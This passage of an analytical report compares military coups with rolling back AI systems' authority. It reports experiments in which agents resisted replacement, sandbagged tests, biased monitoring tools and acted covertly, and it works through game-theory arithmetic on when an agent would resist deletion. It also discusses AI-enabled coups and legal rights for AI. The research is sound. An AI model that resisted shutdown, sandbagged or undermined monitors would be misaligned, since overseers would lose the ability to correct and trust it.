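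Some of Haiku 5.5's behavior was fairly innocent. In 43% of its cases, it handed the decision back to the person. This counts as delay because the person had delegated the decision, but many employers would welcome it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior is harder to excuse. It acted covertly in 55% of its cases, interfered directly in 46%, and blocked the outcome in nearly 90%.

Agents' written statements were a poor guide to their actions. The two matched in only 43% of self-preservation cases, and in another 35% the agent promised to act but never did. This is a reason for caution about evidence that consists of models' own words. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for a research group that opposes how developers retire models, reports that older Claude models express a strong aversion to their retirement and newer ones much less. Starlight suspects that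 the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. That is possible, but better training would produce the same change in what they say.

### Their own fate or the task

SURVIVAL is most useful for understanding motives because Zhang and colleagues changed one feature of a scenario at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which it blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%, the largest effect of any change. Haiku 5.5's rate fell by 39 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed.

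Agents gave their own fate as the reason in 37% of the cases of self-preservation, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. A model's stated reason proves little by itself, but here the stated reasons responded to different changes. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, cases citing their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of episodes, while cases citing the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task fell by about half and the others did not change. Self-preservation therefore seems to include at least two kinds of behaviour.

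Zhang and colleagues also wrote pairs of scenarios that kept the task the same but changed whether the outcome would affect the agent. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in only 5% when the score had no such consequence. They also did biased work on a monitoring tool more often when it would watch them (21%) than when it would watch another agent or a human employee (7%). Effects on their own future therefore seem to influence what the agents do.

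Two other comparisons suggest that the resistance was not driven by self-interest. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%). Someone who saw only the clinic case could easily have taken the resistance for a survival drive.

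Earlier studies of single pressures disagreed. Hopman and colleagues found that, for one model with one prompt, removing a threat of deletion nearly eliminated covert misbehaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents took a forbidden shortcut. Both findings can be right if models differ as much as Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in these results.

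SURVAIVAL's main weakness is that its comparisons of pressures come from only 12 scenarios with the same basic plot, in which the simulated person falls silent after handing over the decision. A real manager would presumably ask why the agent was still running. Some failures also came from limited ability, as when an agent ended the conversation too early.

### What the risk assessments add

Developers now publish overall assessments of their models' alignment, or how reliably the models act as their developers intend. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". These ratings cover every way misaligned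 models might cause a catastrophe, so they do not specifically measure how models react to being replaced. Still, the company became somewhat more worried during a period when its models had perfect scores on the blackmail test.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low, mainly because of the limits of what the models can do, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on the company's own report, and Anthropic could veto it, though it removed nothing. If METR is right, the low rating is poor evidence that training has made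 models reliably willing to step aside.

In summer 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents do not suggest that the models wanted to keep their positions. The willingness to do harm is close to what Kutasov and colleagues saw in the blackmail transcripts.

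### Is there a lasting interest in keeping authority?

An agent with a lasting interest in keeping its access would try to keep it even after finishing its work, with a capable successor ready and nobody else depending on the agent, and would do so in many different settings. Some of the 2026 results suggest such an interest, especially the wrong answers that agents gave to avoid replacement. But 24% is far from a constant drive, and those agents knew that a high score meant deletion. Much of the other behaviour changed with the name of the AI, the wording of the request, the value of the work or a modest amount of training. Overall, the behaviour looks more like a set of habits that particular situations bring out than a lasting interest.

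The experiments also provide little evidence about authority in particular. Their agents are given a role in a few paragraphs of instructions and, in SURVAIVAL, hold it for at most 20 turns of conversation. None of the studies described here gave an agent real responsibilities for months and then took them away. The closest equivalent is the set of SURVAIVAL scenarios in which the agent must give up access or computing power. These produced the highest rate of self-preservation of any type of decision, 69%, and all 15 models showed some, whereas scenarios about accepting shutdown ranked near the middle. That figure probably rests on only a handful of situations, since the 46 basic scenarios were spread over nine types of decision, but it suggests that researchers have focused too much on shutdown and too little on the loss of access or computing power.

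An agent with no lasting interest in its position can still work out, on each job, that keeping its access would help it finish. Someone trying to withdraw that access would then meet the same resistance every time, even though nothing had carried over from the last job. Clear priorities and a working fallback should help against resistance that comes from the task, and in SURVAIVAL a fallback did. But an agent that cared about its own continuation would have no reason to stop resisting once the work was safe.

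## What the coup cases imply for taking authority back from AI systems

An army with reserved domains wants to keep its position, does work that civilians cannot easily replace and has the weapons to defy them. With AI, the motive, the work and the means to resist may belong to different parties. Resistance to a rollback (the withdrawal of authority, access or influence) could come from the system itself, the firm that supplies it or the officials who depend on it. Several authors have written about these possibilities, but where no source is cited, the comparisons with coups are this report's own untested inferences from the earlier cases.

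### Who would hold the veto

AI systems could gain influence that people cannot take back, even if nobody seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and make decisions. As AI gets better at this work, a company that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that does not. Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes it harder to go back. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

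In that situation, officials could not take authority back from AI systems because they could not do without them. Nobody would be threatening the officials, so the arrangement would not meet Valenzuela's test for a reserved domain. The people who run the tax office or the air defences would hold the veto, because they could truthfully say that nothing would work without the system.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A society that noticed the loss early might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that companies that profit from AI will use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That is plausible when rules would hurt a whole industry, but less plausible when one agency wants to cancel one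 contract.

A person could also use AI to seize power. Every coup described earlier needed many people to obey orders, and the attempts in Burkina Faso in 2015 and Turkey in 2016 failed because too few did. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey one person. They also warned that someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that a government later adopts.

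The danger in such a coup would come from the system's obedience, so training systems never to resist their operators would not help and could make matters worse. This danger overlaps with that of a system with aims of its own, because anyone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with weapons or computer networks, which such a system could then use for itself.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

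The clearest real conflict over an AI veto so far is between the Pentagon and a supplier, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used the company's Claude since 2024. Its terms for the military included bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans.

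The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions, which he said belonged to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model in the middle of a war, and said that the company wanted an approval role in operations. Michael later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit.

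Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It accepted that the government makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase them out.

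Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The court found that Anthropic's limits existed only in contracts and that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

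In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reviewed Anthropic's exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, the judges who later formed the majority stressed how unpredictable AI models are. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier's models. CCIA, an industry association that had backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk.

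On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

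The dispute meets only one of Valenzuela's two conditions, although Hegseth's word "veto" suggests a comparison with tutelage. Elected leaders did want control of the area, but the obstacle was a contract they could end, with a company that had no means of enforcing it.

The government depended on Claude to some degree. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Such dependence gives a supplier bargaining power, whether it sells AI models or jet engines.

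Hegseth's complaint would be stronger if only one or two firms could supply such systems and all of them set the same limits, because private companies would then be deciding military policy that voters could not change. Congress could set limits by law without that problem. But limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons also obstruct the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, so removing a supplier's veto without replacing it with a legal one would leave fewer people able to refuse.

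### Testing the comparison

For the AI system itself, the comparison with an army is weak at several points.

| | Armed force | AI system | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of force | Holds weapons and bases | Has the access that operators give it | Lower, unless it runs weapons or key networks |
| Common identity | Shared training, ranks and loyalties | Many copies of one model, often with no shared memory | Unclear |
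| Careers | Officers can lose rank, income and freedom | None, though an agent may need to stay in place to finish a task | Lower |
| Removal | Needs another armed force | Operators can cut off access quickly | Lower |
| Retraining | Takes a generation of officers | Takes far less time, but the result is hard to verify | Lower if it works |
| Replacement | Other units can often take over | Users may have no working alternative | Higher |

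Copying could make it either harder or easier to take authority back from AI systems. Coups often fail because officers cannot be sure what other units will do. Copies of one model would probably respond alike to the same situation, so they might coordinate without persuading one another. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, partly for this reason. But an operator who finds a fault in one copy knows that the others have it too, whereas a government that uncovers one disloyal colonel learns much less about the rest of its army.

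The cases also differ in which side expects to lose power. An army facing reform is strong today and expects to be weak later, whereas the usual forecasts about AI have people strong today and possibly weak later. The commitment problem then gives people a reason to strike first, because an AI system could not bind itself to restraint once it became powerful. Salib and Goldstein make this argument and compare the situation to the preventive wars that established powers have fought against rising ones.

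Another difference is that an AI agent facing deletion has almost nothing left to lose, so a much smaller chance of success can justify resistance. In the earlier worked example, officers who were certain to lose their position still had an income of 4 a period after reform, and needed a 0.42 chance of success to justify a coup. Suppose instead that an AI agent receives 10 this period and faces certain deletion at the end of it. Complying is worth 10 and a successful takeover is worth 110, so the agent does better by resisting if its chance of success is above 0.09.

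This assumes that the agent values its own future, and agents in the experiments on replacement showed only limited signs of doing so. However, they blocked the outcome half as often when they faced restriction instead of deletion, a difference in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

### Announcing first or weakening first

We can use the same example to compare two ways of carrying out a rollback. An operator can announce the rollback and then reduce the other side's capacity to resist, or reduce that capacity first and then announce the rollback. As before, the chance of reform is 0.2 a period once reform is under way, and the operator can cut the chance that resistance succeeds from 0.7 to 0.5.

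| Situation | Value of complying | Value of resisting | Does resisting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform announced, capacity still intact | 61 | 77 | Yes |
| No reform expected, capacity still intact | 100 | 77 | No |
| Capacity reduced, then reform announced | 61 | 55 | No |
| Capacity still intact, but the whole plan leaks | 65 | 77 | Yes |

Weakening the other side first is safer, but the last row shows a case where it fails. If the other side learns that it will be weaker next period and that reform will follow, it can expect 10 now and a position worth 61 afterwards, which together are worth about 65 today. It therefore does better by resisting at once. In this example, an openly visible plan is safe only if the other side's initial chance of resisting successfully is below about 0.59.

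Civilian governments taking power back from an army can rarely avoid a period in which the army knows what is coming and can still prevent it, because soldiers notice when a government builds up a rival force. Operators of AI systems often can avoid it, because cancelling passwords and network access can take seconds. Where access can be cut that quickly, authority is easier to take back from an AI system than from an army.

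The advantage disappears if the organisation cannot manage without the system, because building a replacement takes months and an agent that handles the organisation's e-mail may read about the plan in that time. A sensible order is therefore to get a fallback working, then narrow the agent's access, and only then retire the agent. Burkina Faso's government similarly waited until the regular army was in the capital before it dissolved the guard.

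Cutting an agent's access first also takes authority away from it, so this step may provoke the resistance it is meant to prevent, at least if the agent has to make the change itself. In the recent experiments, agents showed more self-preservation when asked to give up access or computing power than in any other type of decision. The remedy is to have someone else make the change, outside the agent's reach.

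Secrecy did not help Nawaz Sharif in 1999, because he had not secured the troops. An operator that regularly hides its plans from its AI systems may also find it harder to make believable promises to them later.

The government announced that it would remove Anthropic's models before it stopped using them, and gave itself six more months to use them. With a supplier like Anthropic, this order hardly mattered and was fairly safe, because the company could not switch the models off. A supplier that ran the system on its own computers would have been in a stronger position.

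### Deadlines

The coups in Burkina Faso and Sudan, compared with Augusto Pinochet's quiet retirement in Chile, suggest that a date known in advance is dangerous mainly when the other side expects to lose its protection on that date.

For AI, this suggests caution about telling a capable agent with wide access exactly when it will be deleted. It doesn't justify keeping retirement dates secret in general. Customers need time to move to another model, and most agents work on short tasks with no memory of earlier ones, so they couldn't use the months before a retirement date to resist it. The risk would grow if agents held the same role for months.

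### Objections as a lesser instrument

Pakistan's Supreme Court blamed the 1999 coup partly on the abolition of a milder way to remove a government. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to train a model never to object or ask for a second opinion while leaving it broad access, because any resistance that remained would be covert.

But Pakistan's history mostly contradicts the court. Valenzuela's argument also supports the opposite conclusion, because giving in to objections can teach the objector to make more of them.

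The better argument for letting an AI system object is that doing so does little harm if people can overrule the system. An objection informs the people in charge but, unlike a veto, does not bind them. A system's refusal to help with plainly illegal orders is different, because a refusal that no single official can override may stop a coup.

### Acting early

Sharif removed his first army chief easily while he was still popular. The case for acting early is stronger with AI, because dependence on it tends to grow. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, an organisation that waits will have fewer people who still know how to do the work. Taking a task back occasionally, before it has to, would preserve those skills and show whether the fallback works.

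Withdrawing authority early also means giving up something useful because of a problem that has not appeared yet, and a company that does this alone may lose business to its rivals. Politicians faced much the same choice with their armies and usually put it off. Acting early is also risky because a capable system that expected people to move against it before it grew stronger would have a reason to hide its abilities.

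### Can people make promises to AI systems?

In the coup models, promises fail because the government can break them once the army is weak. Salib and Goldstein ask what the law could do about a similar problem between people and AI systems that are capable, plan ahead and have goals of their own. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. People can attack by shutting down or retraining the AI, and the AI can attack by disempowering people.

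| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A right not to be switched off is the obvious remedy, but a fragile one. In one version of the game, the right guarantees the AI 1,500 if it obeys and leaves people 3,500 if they go on exploiting it. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000. For the right to work, the AI must get more than 1,000 and people must keep more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. If an unanswered attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right can work.

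Salib and Goldstein also doubt that anyone would believe the promise, because every gain for the AI is a loss for people, who could repeal the right when it became a burden. Acemoglu and colleagues give a similar reason why soldiers do not believe promises of future wages.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Each trade would leave both sides a little better off, and over time the gains from trade would exceed the gains from war. In a simple numerical example, a successful attack is worth 10 once, while each round of honest trade is worth 4, so three rounds are worth more than the attack. Both sides benefit as each trade happens, as a soldier does from a wage paid today. Trade still doesn't guarantee peace, because each side would attack if it expected the other to.

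The rights would also give AI systems something a court could take away. An agent that expects deletion anyway has no reason to fear a fine. Salib and Goldstein would grant the basic rights before the systems are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate. They would withhold others, including comprehensive privacy and a right to self-improvement.

One objection they address is that people may eventually have nothing to sell. They reply that, because of comparative advantage, even an AI that is better at everything may gain by leaving less valuable work to people, as long as its own time is scarce. They concede that this argument fails if the AI is extremely powerful, or if it competes with people for something they need to live, such as energy. The coup models suggest that conflict could start earlier. If people saw that their labour would soon be worthless, they too would have a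 reason to attack while they still could.

Another objection is that a society may find it hard to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would quickly unite to override those rights if some AI systems did something frightening. This makes the rights safer for people but less valuable to AI systems, because a system that had kept every contract could lose its property over what other systems did.

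Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss this proposal, but their argument counts against it. In their account, one way people lose control of the economy is that AI systems command a growing share of economic resources, and perhaps even own themselves. Rights that prevented a violent conflict could therefore speed up a gradual loss of human influence.

Owning property has not consistently kept armies from seizing power. Chile's officers kept their income from copper and stayed in barracks, while Sudan's generals had large businesses and seized power partly to protect them. Owners may avoid a fight for fear of losing their property, or start one to protect it. Fearon and Francois add that officers trust mines they control more than legal rights. An AI system's property would consist only of legal rights, enforced by courts that people run.

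A more modest guarantee would be to restrict or store a retired system instead of deleting it. Storage costs little, so the promise is easier to believe than one that becomes harder to keep. In the worked example, leaving an agent with 4 per period raises the minimum chance of success at which it would resist from 0.09 to 0.42. But a stored copy can be stolen or restarted, and storage wouldn't reassure an agent that resists only because its task is unfinished.
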